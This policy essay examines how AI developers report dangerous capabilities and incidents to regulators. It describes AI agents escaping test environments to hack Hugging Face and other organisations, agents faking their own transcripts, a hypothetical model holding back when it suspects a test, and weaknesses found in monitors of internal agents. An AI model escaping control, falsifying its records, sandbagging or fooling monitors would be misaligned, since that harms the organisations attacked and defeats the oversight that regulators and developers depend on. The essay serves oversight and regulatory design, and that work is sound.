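Some developers have promised to tell governments more than the law requires. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind said it would aim to share information with appropriate government authorities if a model reached a critical capability level, its term for a danger threshold, and posed an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Google DeepMind itself judges whether both conditions hold. If a model crosses the threshold but the company considers its safeguards adequate, the promise does not apply, and the authorities get no chance to disagree.

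Stelling and colleagues scored the safety frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. Most of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions, including whether to pause development, so outsiders can hardly tell whether a company has broken a commitment. The scores measure only what companies wrote down, and a company might do more in practice.

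OpenAI has also published a framework that, according to LawAI, indicates it is willing to share information voluntarily. LawAI warns that competitive or internal pressures could change a company's mind.

Two recent cases give some reason for that warning. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had breached the country's Medicare statistics portal, and then wrote to a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and said it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside laboratory's test, and disclosed it only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment.

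### Three findings under these rules

Suppose novices complete 46% of a biological weapons planning test with a new model's help and 20% with only a search engine. The developer's policy calls for new protections above 40%. Nobody has tried to make a weapon, and the developer has not released the model.

This score is not a serious incident in the EU or a critical safety incident in any of the three states. If the developer has signed the Code and plans a European launch, the score belongs in the model report. In California, it belongs in the transparency report at release and possibly in the next summary of internal-use risk. If the test ended the day after the last summary, the state could wait almost three months to learn the score.

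A developer that shelves the model and does not use it internally may not have to report the result to anyone. The model would still be dangerous, because somebody could steal it. A company bound by the Code would have five days to report a theft, but California would not require a report until the theft led to death or injury. The federal key practices do not cover the test result either, because the model did exactly what the testers asked.

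**An agent that leaves its test environment.** In run 37, the model reached the open internet through a configuration error and probed another company's server. Suppose the model never got into the server and the engineers stopped it.

The state laws almost certainly do not apply, because there was no injury and the model exploited an error without deceiving anyone. In the EU, the probe likely falls short of a serious cybersecurity breach, and LawAI says the rules do not make clear whether near-misses count. Run 37 is a control incident under the federal definition, so the federal request for a report is the clearest, but the federal regime cannot enforce it. Even the key practices may not require notice to the other company, because they cover systems that an agent compromised or exploited, and this agent only probed.

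Suppose a model reaches the file in only 10 of 50 runs, below the developer's threshold. But in six of the failed runs, its written reasoning suggests that it recognised that it was being tested and held back. Two testers think the model is hiding its ability, and two others think this reads too much into a few odd sentences.

The exclusion in the state laws does not apply, because the testers designed the evaluation to measure hacking and not to provoke deception. The model may have used deceptive techniques to defeat monitoring, but the testers cannot tell whether that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, because they do not know how capable the model really is. Arnold and Llerena object that under these laws a developer owes a report only once it has the information that officials need to judge a risk, although incident reports are supposed to produce that information. In the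 EU, the six runs belong in the model report, because without them the score of 20% looks more reassuring than it is.

### How each regime treated the Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when agents built on them left the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The model mainly responsible was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model on July 9, while the incident was under way. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI acknowledged its agents' role on July 21.

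Arnold and Llerena checked soon afterwards whether the event met the state definition. It had caused limited financial damage and no physical injury, so only the deception category could apply. They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, although public accounts did not yet show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The evaluation was not designed to provoke a real attack on a company, so the exclusion for such tests arguably did not apply. The hardest element to satisfy was a materially increased catastrophic risk, because the event was far from causing mass injury or $1 billion in damage.

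LawAI later reported that some agents had successfully faked their own transcripts. That makes deception easier to argue but does little to establish the catastrophic-risk element. LawAI also noted that SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and that public data does not show whether the internal model passed that threshold.

California's government has acted as though the law fell short. On September 18, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes. TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI* lists a proposal to update the state's definition so that it covers losses of control like this one. The proposal suggests that the state is not confident the current definition covers the attack, but the order is not a legal ruling on that question. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety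 plans* (2026) describes the existing threshold as high and says that advocates of tougher rules want it lowered to cover more incidents of this kind.

Recommendations announced in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) would expand incident reporting and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, but they are not yet law.

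California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, instead sued OpenAI on November 16 for inadequate safeguards, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He alleged a public nuisance and violations of the state's Unfair Competition Law. Both claims rest on law that is much older and more general than SB 53. His choice fits the view that the reporting duty did not clearly apply, but he may have had other reasons for it. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified.

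The New York and Illinois laws, which had not taken effect, use the same definition as California's. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met that definition.

OpenAI reported the breach to the EU's AI Office. Commission officials said at the end of July that both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had broken into three organisations' systems during tests, had informed them before the incidents became public. EU law may not have required either company to do so.

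The dispute is partly about whether the AI Act applies before a model goes on the market. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development at that stage, but not testing in real-world conditions. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*, relaying Euronews reporting, says that experts therefore think the Act does not apply to these incidents. A Commission official disagreed, arguing that the Act can apply if a model breaks out of its test environment and affects the EU market.

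LawAI reaches the same result with a narrower argument. The reporting duty applies even if a model on the EU market contributed only indirectly to a serious incident, so GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack could have triggered it. The report would then have to cover the internal model too, because omitting the main attacker would leave out "relevant information" that Article 55 requires. This argument depends on Sol having been on the market at the right time. It would not cover an attack by internal models alone, which a developer would have to report only under the official's broader reading or a duty that does not depend on market launch.

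The official's reading fits the purpose of the rules better, since a company in Paris suffers the same damage whether or not the attacking model is on sale there. But a developer cannot be sure a court would adopt it. OpenAI seems to have applied it inconsistently. LawAI says OpenAI did not report a May incident in which its agents flooded the software registry RubyGems with packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

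The AI Office considered the companies' voluntary accounts insufficient and asked for more. Fischer and Presta call this an investigation, while Hardwareluxx describes only requests for information and adds that nobody has established a breach of the Act.

### A rule for doubtful cases

A reporting deadline can pass while lawyers argue about definitions, so a developer should decide in advance how to handle unclear cases. The following rule is a suggestion based on gaps in these laws, and no authority has adopted it.

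1. If someone could soon die or suffer serious injury, contact the authority best placed to prevent it within 24 hours, whatever the legal category.
2. If competent reviewers disagree about whether a duty applies, assume that it does. File with every regulator whose law might apply, by the shortest of their deadlines, and explain the doubt in a sentence or two.
3. If they agree that no duty applies, ask whether the finding surprised the testers, showed an advanced ability in a high-risk field, or revealed that a safeguard had failed. If the answer to any of these is yes, send a short voluntary notice.
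4. Otherwise, record the decision and the reason for it, and mention the finding in the next scheduled report.

The questions in step 3 adapt criteria that Arnold and Llerena propose for future reporting laws. The biological score and run 37 both lead to a voluntary notice. The ambiguous result falls under step 2 because the testers disagree about the model's ability, and therefore about whether the deception category applies. A developer operating in all the jurisdictions in the table would report this result within 72 hours once the New York and Illinois laws are in force.

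A voluntary notice should go to at least one body that can test the claim and one that can act on it. For a Californian developer, those might be CAISI and the Office of Emergency Services, plus the AI Office if the model is on sale in Europe or has affected anyone there. The developer should find the right contacts before it needs them, so it doesn't have to write to a public inbox, as OpenAI did in Australia.

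The rule also guards against the well-meaning omissions in Kőszegi's model, where a considerate sender reports clear passes and the worst results but withholds those near the threshold. Reviewers are most likely to disagree about the results near the threshold, and under the rule their disagreement leads to a report. The rule works only if reviewers can disagree freely, so whoever is responsible for the AI model's launch date should not choose them or have the final say.

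### Whether to report more than the law asks

The main argument for reporting more is that the legal triggers mostly come too late. Arnold and Llerena point out that if only mass deaths and billion-dollar losses must be reported, governments will learn little they don't already know. Near-misses can show which controls keep failing before a failure hurts someone. Hoefer adds that regulators can use a body of reports to identify events that look alarming in tests but rarely lead to harm, which would help them avoid overreacting to the next one.

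Developers have good reasons to hesitate. A candid report may state what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer notes that this could be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to anyone trying to prevent the next incident. Under the EU's Code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but a regulator can still penalise the conduct that led to the incident. A voluntary notice may also have weaker protection than a mandatory one. California's public-records exemption covers reports of critical safety incidents, and it is doubtful whether it extends to events that don't meet the definition of one.

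According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*, California alleges that OpenAI publicly reported 27 loss-of-control incidents but told investigators of more than 80. No court has tested the allegation, and the incidents were not necessarily all successful attacks. California uses the gap between the two figures against OpenAI, so partial disclosure did not protect the company. But another developer might conclude from the case that it is safer not to count its incidents.

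Another objection, that trivial reports would overwhelm regulators, seems unlikely to hold for events. After the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic reviewed more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which models had accessed other organisations' systems. Even if near-misses were a hundred times as common, the review would have produced about 300 reports. The true number may be higher, since Anthropic later disclosed other kinds of unintended action, but a few trained staff using a short form could handle several hundred.

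Every test run produces a score, so reporting each one immediately would bury the important ones. It makes more sense to report unexpected events and scores that cross a danger threshold promptly, and to leave other scores for scheduled reports. LawAI recommends a similar arrangement for California. Developers would report observable events, such as a model's escape from its controls or an autonomous cyberattack, whether or not harm followed. They would also send quarterly risk reports, with an update within 24 hours if a risk substantially exceeded the level they last reported.

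A wider reporting duty could also discourage testing, as in Denisenko and colleagues' model. Arnold and Llerena therefore want minimum requirements for the assessments themselves, and LawAI would add a duty to maintain reasonable procedures for detecting incidents.

Voluntary reporting also disadvantages the most open company, which attracts scrutiny that a more secretive rival avoids. A law that binds both companies removes much of that disadvantage, which may be one reason developers have begun to ask for one. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security controls and compromise its confidential information.

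## What a report of a dangerous capability should contain

Suppose the developer in the mock-network example reports to the regulator that "the model took over the network in 62% of runs". This is true, but an official can't do much with it without knowing whether the safeguards were on, how many runs there were, and whether a competent hacker could have done the same in an afternoon.

A useful report would have twelve fields: threat scenario, model version, access and safeguards, task set, elicitation, scoring, human baseline, results, threshold, judgement, dissent, and what the testers did not test. Most are adapted from STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests that McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues proposed in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025).

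### Twelve fields, and what an official cannot conclude without them

A threat scenario states who might misuse the model, with what resources and for what purpose. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a small group with about $15,000 and no more than an undergraduate science degree. Without a scenario, the official can't tell whom the model would help, because advice that is useless to a trained virologist may be valuable to a novice.

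Developers often keep training a model while outsiders test it, so the report should identify the exact version tested and explain how it differs from the released version. Otherwise the official cannot tell whether the result applies to the model people are using. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares company reports on this point. Some state that the final safety tests used the released version, and others do not mention whether they did.

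The entry on access and safeguards should state how long the testers had, what they could see, and which safeguards were active. Without it, readers can't tell whether a low score means that the model lacks the ability or only that it refused. The entry can be short. SecureBio, a biosecurity testing group, used two sentences to report that it had access to two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5 from April 2 to April 9, 2026, with the filter for biological content switched off. The entry should list each safeguard separately, because switching off a filter does not remove refusals that the developer trained into the model.

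The report should give the number of questions or exercises behind the score (the task set), how the testers chose them, and at least one example with dangerous details removed. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons in Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4. That report included no sample question, so readers could not tell whether the test required planning or only the recall of facts.

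The report should list the tools, prompts, number of attempts, computing budget and staff time that testers used to elicit the capability. Without this information, regulators cannot judge whether the score is close to the model's limit or whether a determined criminal would get much further.

Scoring rules can hide progress between models. OpenAI's report on its o3 model used a virology test in which the model picked one correct answer, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. When the test's designers later required models to pick out every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. An official who saw only the 59% would have concluded that the new model was no better. (The designers published their recommended method after OpenAI's report, so OpenAI could not have followed it.)

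The report should include a human baseline, which shows how well people do on the same tasks, and say who those people were and how much time they had. Without a baseline, an official cannot tell whether a score of 60% is alarming. Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro's results only with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The comparison is imperfect because the experts took a harder version of one test.

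Results should include the number of runs, the average, the best run and an interval showing how far chance could have shifted the average. "The model always succeeded" could mean three successes in three runs, which is compatible with a true success rate as low as 29%, or ten in ten, which is compatible with a rate as low as 69%. STREAM asks for the best run as well as the average because a single dangerous answer may be enough to cause harm. The results field should also record unplanned events like the escape in run 37, which an official would otherwise see only as one more failure. STREAM has no criterion for such events.

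The report should give the threshold, which is the score that would change what the developer does, and the date the developer set it. Without the date, the official cannot tell whether the developer chose the threshold before or after seeing the model's score. McCaslin and colleagues distinguish between scores that rule an ability out and scores that rule it in, and a single test may do only one of these. On an easy multiple-choice test, scoring below novices is strong evidence that a model lacks expert skill, while scoring above them only shows that more testing is necessary.

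In the judgement field, the developer states what it concludes, which results mattered most, what it will do, and what evidence would have changed its conclusion. Without this field, an official would have the scores but could not tell whether the developer finds them worrying.

Reporting dissent means stating how many testers disagreed with the judgement, why, and how the company settled the matter. A finding of "no threshold crossed" may be unanimous or the result of a five-to-three vote, and an official would probably want more tests after a split vote. STREAM also calls for reporting how long the team had to consider the results before release, since a judgement made in an afternoon deserves less trust than one made over two weeks.

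Finally, the report should list the relevant abilities and conditions that nobody tested. Readers tend to assume that a danger is absent if the report doesn't mention it, as the receivers in the disclosure experiments did.

### How STREAM works, and how real reports scored

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups: the test's relevance to a threat, its construction and grading, elicitation, the model's performance, the baseline, and the interpretation of results. Some criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, so normally no more than 23 apply to one test.

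The three lead authors each extended an earlier checklist by one of their colleagues and then merged their drafts. They revised the merged draft after comments from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Five people then used a near-final version to score two recent reports, to see whether different readers would give similar grades.

A report gets half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum and a full point for meeting its fuller requirement. For statistical uncertainty, the minimum is a properly labelled confidence interval, and the fuller requirement adds the number of runs and figures in readable form. All the information has to be in one document, so that readers don't have to look for a baseline in a separate paper. McCaslin and colleagues consider a report sufficient for independent scrutiny only if it fully meets every criterion.

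Reed and colleagues applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, all of which appeared before it existed.

| Report | Most criteria met, at least partly, on any one test |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 | 11 of 20 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 11 of 23 |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5 of 19 |

Of the 23 criteria, 16 were met at least partly by one or more of the three companies, and eight of those were met fully. No report met the other seven. None contained a sample question, full details of elicitation, or a concrete statement of the evidence that would have changed its conclusion. A company that adopted the other two companies' best practices could therefore improve its reports a great deal, but would still leave out some of the information officials most need.

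Reed, McCaslin and Righetti all helped to write STREAM, so they were scoring reports against their own standard, although they showed the companies their grades and considered objections. They also chose three of the most detailed reports available, so the average report was probably worse. The scores cannot show whether developers have improved since. Version 1 of STREAM was still the latest when they used it in October 2025, and its designers expect to revise it.

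STREAM is also limited to chemistry and biology tests with a fixed set of questions or tasks. It offers preliminary guidance for studies that measure how much a model helps human volunteers. McCaslin and colleagues think extending it to cybersecurity would be relatively straightforward, and the twelve fields above are one attempt to do so.

### Results with and without safeguards

The mock-network developer's results were 4% with safeguards on and 62% with them off. *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2025) argues that a regulator needs both numbers, because the right response depends on the combination.

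| | Released model refuses dangerous requests | Released model complies with them |
|---|---|---|
| No dangerous ability without safeguards | Probably safe to release, even for anyone to download | Probably safe for now, but the developer should fix the safeguards before its next model |
| Dangerous ability without safeguards | May be safe to offer online with restrictions, if the developer protects the model from theft | Not safe to release until the safeguards are stronger |

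The mock-network model belongs in the bottom left. A regulator that saw only the 4% figure might let the developer publish the model for download, and anyone could then strip out the safeguards. A regulator that saw only the 62% figure might block an online service whose safeguards worked.

Bowen and colleagues tried the method on four models from 2024, so the numbers illustrate the argument but don't measure current models. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o correctly answered 70–75% of about 400 multiple-choice questions on hazardous chemistry, compared with about 55% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 45% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The team then turned some of the questions into 39 openly dangerous requests. GPT-4o complied with about half of them, and the other three models complied with 10–15%.

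If 60% on the chemistry questions counts as dangerous, GPT-4o should not have been on sale without stronger safeguards. At that threshold, o1 was acceptable as an online service, and the other two models might have been safe to download. If the threshold is 80%, all four models pass, and GPT-4o's weak refusals are a reason to worry about its successor. The response therefore depends heavily on a threshold that Bowen and colleagues chose as an illustration.

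The measurements were also rough. The team had no access to versions without safeguards, so it estimated ability from questions mild enough for the released models to answer. With 39 requests, the difference between complying with 10% and 15% is about two requests.

Bowen and colleagues argue that testing a model's refusals is useful even if the model cannot help make a weapon, because the test shows whether the same safeguards are likely to hold on a more capable model. Some developers would say that one good argument for safety is enough, and that refusals hardly matter if the model lacks the ability to help. The prospect of more capable models is a good reason to run the test, but a weaker reason to make every developer of a harmless model report the results.

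Another objection is that a version without safeguards is dangerous because somebody could steal it. Bowen and colleagues think strict security can manage this risk. If a model has a dangerous ability, the regulator has few alternatives, since stealing the ordinary model could expose the same ability.

Removing safeguards does not always reveal everything a model can do. McCaslin and colleagues note that o1 scored higher with safeguards than without them on two chemical and biological tests, possibly because the extra training that stopped the model from refusing also made it less capable. A developer should therefore report both scores, even when it expects one to be higher.

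### The report formats in use

Developers already write several kinds of report. A system card, also called a model card or model report, is the public document that describes a new model and its safety tests. The others go to regulators or cover a particular kind of risk.

| Format | Audience | Timing | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | The public | Usually at release | Often sample questions, full elicitation details, and what would have changed the conclusion |
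| EU model report | The AI Office | Before launch in the EU | Models that the developer never puts on the EU market |
| Anthropic's risk reports | The public, with more detail for outside reviewers | Set by Anthropic | Internal material that only the reviewers see |
| Internal-use summary in California | The Office of Emergency Services | Normally every three months | Any risk that the developer did not assess |
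| Outside tester's report | The public, a government or the developer | After a period of access | Usually the developer's own threshold and decision |

None of these formats replaces another. A system card reaches many experts who could find a mistake, but it appears after the release decision. The EU report arrives in time for that decision, but few outsiders can check it. A sensible developer would keep one master record with all twelve fields and draw each report from it. Any difference between two reports would then be a deliberate omission that the developer could explain.

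Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* concerns the risk that a model will undermine its developer's work. Anthropic let METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, read existing internal documents and question Anthropic's staff. METR could therefore check the company's reasoning as well as its scores, which is seldom possible with a system card.

Reports on internal use have the least settled contents. A company may run its strongest model on its own systems for months before selling it. According to Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, neither California's SB 53 nor the EU's code specifies what a developer must disclose about this. Their proposal covers any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as writing training data or testing other models, even if customers can use it too. They want developers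 to answer questions of four kinds:

- Capabilities: how does the model differ from those on sale, how well does it do on tests of AI research, and what share of the company's computing does it use?
- Use: what work does it do, does it run without human guidance for minutes or for days, and what share of its changes to the training process does an expert review?
- Safeguards: how does the company monitor the model, and has anyone tried to make it fool the monitors?
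- Governance: who may use it, which uses are forbidden, and what will the company do if it misbehaves?

The question about fooling the monitors has already proved useful. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new weaknesses. Before he started, a statement that monitoring was in place would have been true, but it would not have revealed these weaknesses.

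Charnock and colleagues suggest new test scores after each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. They accept that the tests are laborious and that the most capable models may be near the top of the scale. The figures on unsupervised hours and human review may therefore be more useful to a regulator. Suppose a company reports that its agents' longest unsupervised run rose from two hours to thirty in one quarter, while the share of changes that an expert reviewed fell from 80% to 25%. An official can see without a benchmark that the company is relying much more on the model's good behaviour.

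METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* recommends analysis that goes beyond these questions. It explains how to study a developer's internal incidents, including whether training might be hiding evidence of worse behaviour. It also covers whether internal agents could do serious harm without anyone noticing. An official would have little basis for judging either from a quarterly summary that left out the incidents.

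### Filling in the form for a simulated network attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A complete attack on it has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a new Anthropic model, on this network. It completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to do so (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*). In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 of 10 for a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in the model's development.

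Both were public posts for a general audience, and AISI may have told the British government more. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses data from the same simulated network, adds details about scoring and tools. The completed form below draws on all three sources.

| Field | What is public | What an official would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Threat scenario | An attacker directs the model and already has access to a small, weakly defended network | Which real organisations have networks like this, and who could obtain the model |
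| Model version | Mythos Preview in April, a newer checkpoint in May | An identifier for each, and which one customers have |
| Access and safeguards | AISI told the model to attack and gave it network access | Which safeguards were on, and how long AISI had |
| Task set | One 32-step network, and a second network with industrial equipment | Results on more networks of the same kind |
| Elicitation | A standard agent with security tools and a budget of 100 million tokens (fragments of text) per attempt | Results with a larger budget, since scores were still rising at the limit |
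| Scoring | Complete attacks, and the average number of steps (22 of 32 in April) | Where the failed attempts stopped, and why |
| Human baseline | An estimate of 20 hours | Times from real experts, with their qualifications |
| Results | 3 of 10, then 6 of 10 | 95% intervals: about 7–65%, then 26–88% |
| Threshold | None | The result that would call for action, chosen before the test |
| Judgement | The model can attack small, weakly defended networks once inside, and AISI cannot say whether it could attack well-defended ones | Whether this justifies restricting the model |
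| Dissent | None | Whether any tester disagreed |
| Not tested | Active defenders, and the effect of setting off alarms | Whether the safeguards on the released model would stop the attack |

The intervals are wide because ten attempts is a small sample. They overlap so much that the counts alone cannot show that the newer checkpoint was better. If the two versions were equally capable, chance would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. AISI had better evidence from the second network, which the April version never completed and the newer one completed in 3 of 10 attempts.

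A hundred attempts with 30 successes would narrow the April interval to about 21–40%. But the intervals cover only chance variation within the test, so more attempts on one network, however many, would not show how the model does on a different one.

The wide interval hardly matters for some decisions. Even if the true rate in April was only 7%, an attacker who made ten independent attempts unnoticed would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once. The lack of defenders in the test therefore matters more than the small number of attempts.

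The posts gave officials enough to tell companies to install security updates, control access and keep logs, as AISI recommended. That advice is sound whether the rate is 7% or 65%. Restricting the model on the same information would be much harder to justify. Suppose the empty entries were filled in and showed that AISI had switched the safeguards off, that only fifty vetted companies could use the model, and that the safeguards blocked the attack in every further test. Officials could then reasonably leave access unchanged and ask how well Anthropic protects the model from theft. If the safeguards had been on and general release was a week away, the same 6 of 10 result would be a strong reason to delay the release.

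The version field also affects comparisons between models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes some sceptics who pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of tests and that its launch had caused no catastrophe. GPT-5.5 completed 3 of 10 attempts at The Last Ones, the same number as the April version of Mythos Preview, but the newer version completed 6. A report that gives only the name "Mythos Preview" could therefore be used to argue either that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview or that GPT-5.5 fell short.

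Newer models have since surpassed both results. In December 2026 AISI announced that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had taken over Zero Energy, a better-defended simulated network, in every completed run. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* notes that AISI had not planted a way into Zero Energy, though it had planted one in The Last Ones.

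AISI also gave more details about the test this time. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), AISI stated that the safeguards were off, that no human or AI team was responding to the attack, and that it had disabled one of Windows' protections. It also disclosed a configuration mistake that gave the models a better starting position than it had intended. Officials need to know about such mistakes because they can make a model look more dangerous than it is.

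The coverage also shows why the results field needs more than one number. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in just over five hours, while Help Net Security gives a median of 15.4 hours. Both may be right if five hours was the fastest run, but a defender would draw different conclusions from them about how quickly to respond. Similarly, "every completed run" means little unless the reader knows how many runs there were and why any others did not finish.

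### Objections to a standard form

The most serious objection is that companies will learn to give answers that satisfy the form but reveal little. McCaslin and colleagues tried to prevent this by replacing vague questions with specific ones. For example, STREAM asks about the qualifications of whoever wrote a test's answer key, rather than how the developer made the test. But they also say that a report can meet the standard even if the tests it describes are badly flawed. A form can't stop fraud either, and one of the warnings they cite is Volkswagen's manipulation of emissions tests on its diesel cars.

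A form still makes evasion harder because it replaces vague claims like "we tested the model thoroughly" with specific ones like "we ran 50 attempts with safeguards off on March 3", which a regulator can check against the logs. The greater danger is that a regulator will judge a report by its total score. Under STREAM's scoring, a report loses as many points for omitting a sample question as for omitting a description of the safeguards, though an official can often manage without the sample question. A regulator should instead treat a few fields as essential and return any report that lacks one of them. For most decisions, these would be the model version, the safeguards, the number of runs, the threshold and what was not tested.

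Forms can also go out of date. *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (Axios, 2026) quotes a warning from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index that "evaluations intended to be challenging for years are saturated in months". AISI spent five months building the Zero Energy test, and a model solved it the first time AISI used it. A form that required results on another test, The Last Ones, would already be nearly useless for comparing the best models.

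This is a reason to keep particular tests out of the form. Which safeguards were on will matter for any test that replaces Zero Energy. Results also go out of date, so STREAM asks developers to predict how the model's performance might improve over the next three to six months, or over 12 to 24 months if anyone can download the model. A developer could also give each result an expiry date, after which the regulator should not rely on it without a new test. Mythos Preview's April result would have needed to expire within weeks.

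The last objection is that a full report could help competitors by revealing details of a company's internal work, and criminals by describing how testers got round the safeguards. Charnock and colleagues add that a misaligned model could learn from such a description how to escape monitoring. Under STREAM, a developer may leave sensitive details out of the public report without losing points if an independent body, such as a government institute, has received them and confirms in the report that it has. Bowen and colleagues similarly want companies to give full results to government institutes, which would publish summaries.

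These arrangements work only if the outside body has time to read what it receives and is free to say when it is dissatisfied. They also do not justify leaving an entry blank. Most of the twelve entries, including the number of runs, the date of the threshold and the existence of dissent, would barely help an attacker. If an entry is too dangerous to print, the developer can state that it has withheld the details, why, and who has them, so that an official knows what to ask for.

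## How to state severity and uncertainty

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had "gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three different organizations". The next morning, Fortune (2026) wrote that the models had "hacked into three other organizations" and compared them with OpenAI's "rogue models". Both descriptions are accurate. But Anthropic called the events closer to an operational failure than a model failure, so its readers might picture a badly connected test machine, while Fortune's readers might picture software out of control.

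Officials can overestimate or underestimate the danger that a result indicates. A developer or tester seldom knows whether its report will reach an anxious reader or a sceptical one, and often it will reach both. The wording therefore has to lead both to the conclusion the evidence supports.

### What readers hear in a probability word

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, assigns fixed probability ranges to seven phrases, such as "very likely" for a probability above 90%. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, showed 223 volunteers sentences based on an IPCC report and asked what probability each phrase was meant to convey. Some volunteers saw only the sentences, some could also open the IPCC's table of definitions, and others saw the numerical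 range beside each phrase.

Among volunteers who saw no numbers in the text, the median interpretation of "very unlikely" was 33%, although the panel defines it as below 10%. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Readers interpret both phrases as closer to 50% than intended, so they underestimate probable dangers as well as overestimating improbable ones. A developer that calls an attack "very unlikely" may leave a regulator thinking it has a one-in-three chance of happening.

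The table of definitions helped only slightly. Putting numbers in the sentence itself helped more, reducing the share of estimates outside the panel's definitions from 53% to 41%. The median reading of "very unlikely" fell to 17%, which is still too high.

*Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) describes a larger study with almost 11,000 responses in 17 languages. In all 25 samples, people took the probability words to mean something closer to 50% than defined, and putting numbers beside the words again made their readings more accurate. Even with the numbers, only 40% of people gave percentages that matched the definitions, Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the news site SciDev.Net. Budescu told them that readers may have mixed in their own opinion of how probable the event was. The participants were members of the public. An official who reads such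 reports every week may learn the definitions, but strong views on AI could still affect that official's reading.

How people read a probability phrase also depends on the event it describes. According to Patt and Schrag (2003), in *Using Specific Language to Describe Risk and Probability*, people think a "slight chance" of rain is larger in London than in Madrid. *Lost in Translation?* cites research in which people read the same phrase as more probable when the outcome was severe. A "slight chance" that a model could help someone make a weapon may therefore sound larger than a "slight chance" that it will miscount a column of figures.

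A probability doesn't help if the event is vague. "There is a 10% chance of significant misuse" leaves the reader to decide what counts as significant. "There is a 10% chance that someone without hacking experience could use this model to take over a twenty-machine network within a week" describes something testers could check.

The report should state severity and probability separately, because "high risk" could describe either a likely but minor harm or an unlikely catastrophe, and these call for different responses. For severity, it should state who would be hurt, roughly how many people, and whether the damage would be reversible.

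### A scale to borrow

The US intelligence community has a standard scale for expressing likelihood, set out in a directive called ICD 203. Developers and testers could adopt it unchanged. The table compares it with the scale used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change.

| US intelligence phrase | Meaning | Nearest climate panel phrase | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | below 1% |
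| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Very unlikely | below 10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | below 33% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | above 66% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Very likely | above 90% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | above 99% |

The American categories are adjacent and do not overlap, whereas the climate panel's "likely" also covers a probability of 98%. The American range for "very likely" also includes 86%, which was people's median interpretation of the phrase when Budescu and colleagues gave them text without numbers.

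The two scales define "very unlikely" differently, which is another reason to print the range every time. In an experiment with the American scale, readers' interpretations matched it 66% of the time when the ranges appeared in brackets in the text, and 32% of the time when they saw no ranges. Putting the ranges behind a link or in a pop-up did not help much.

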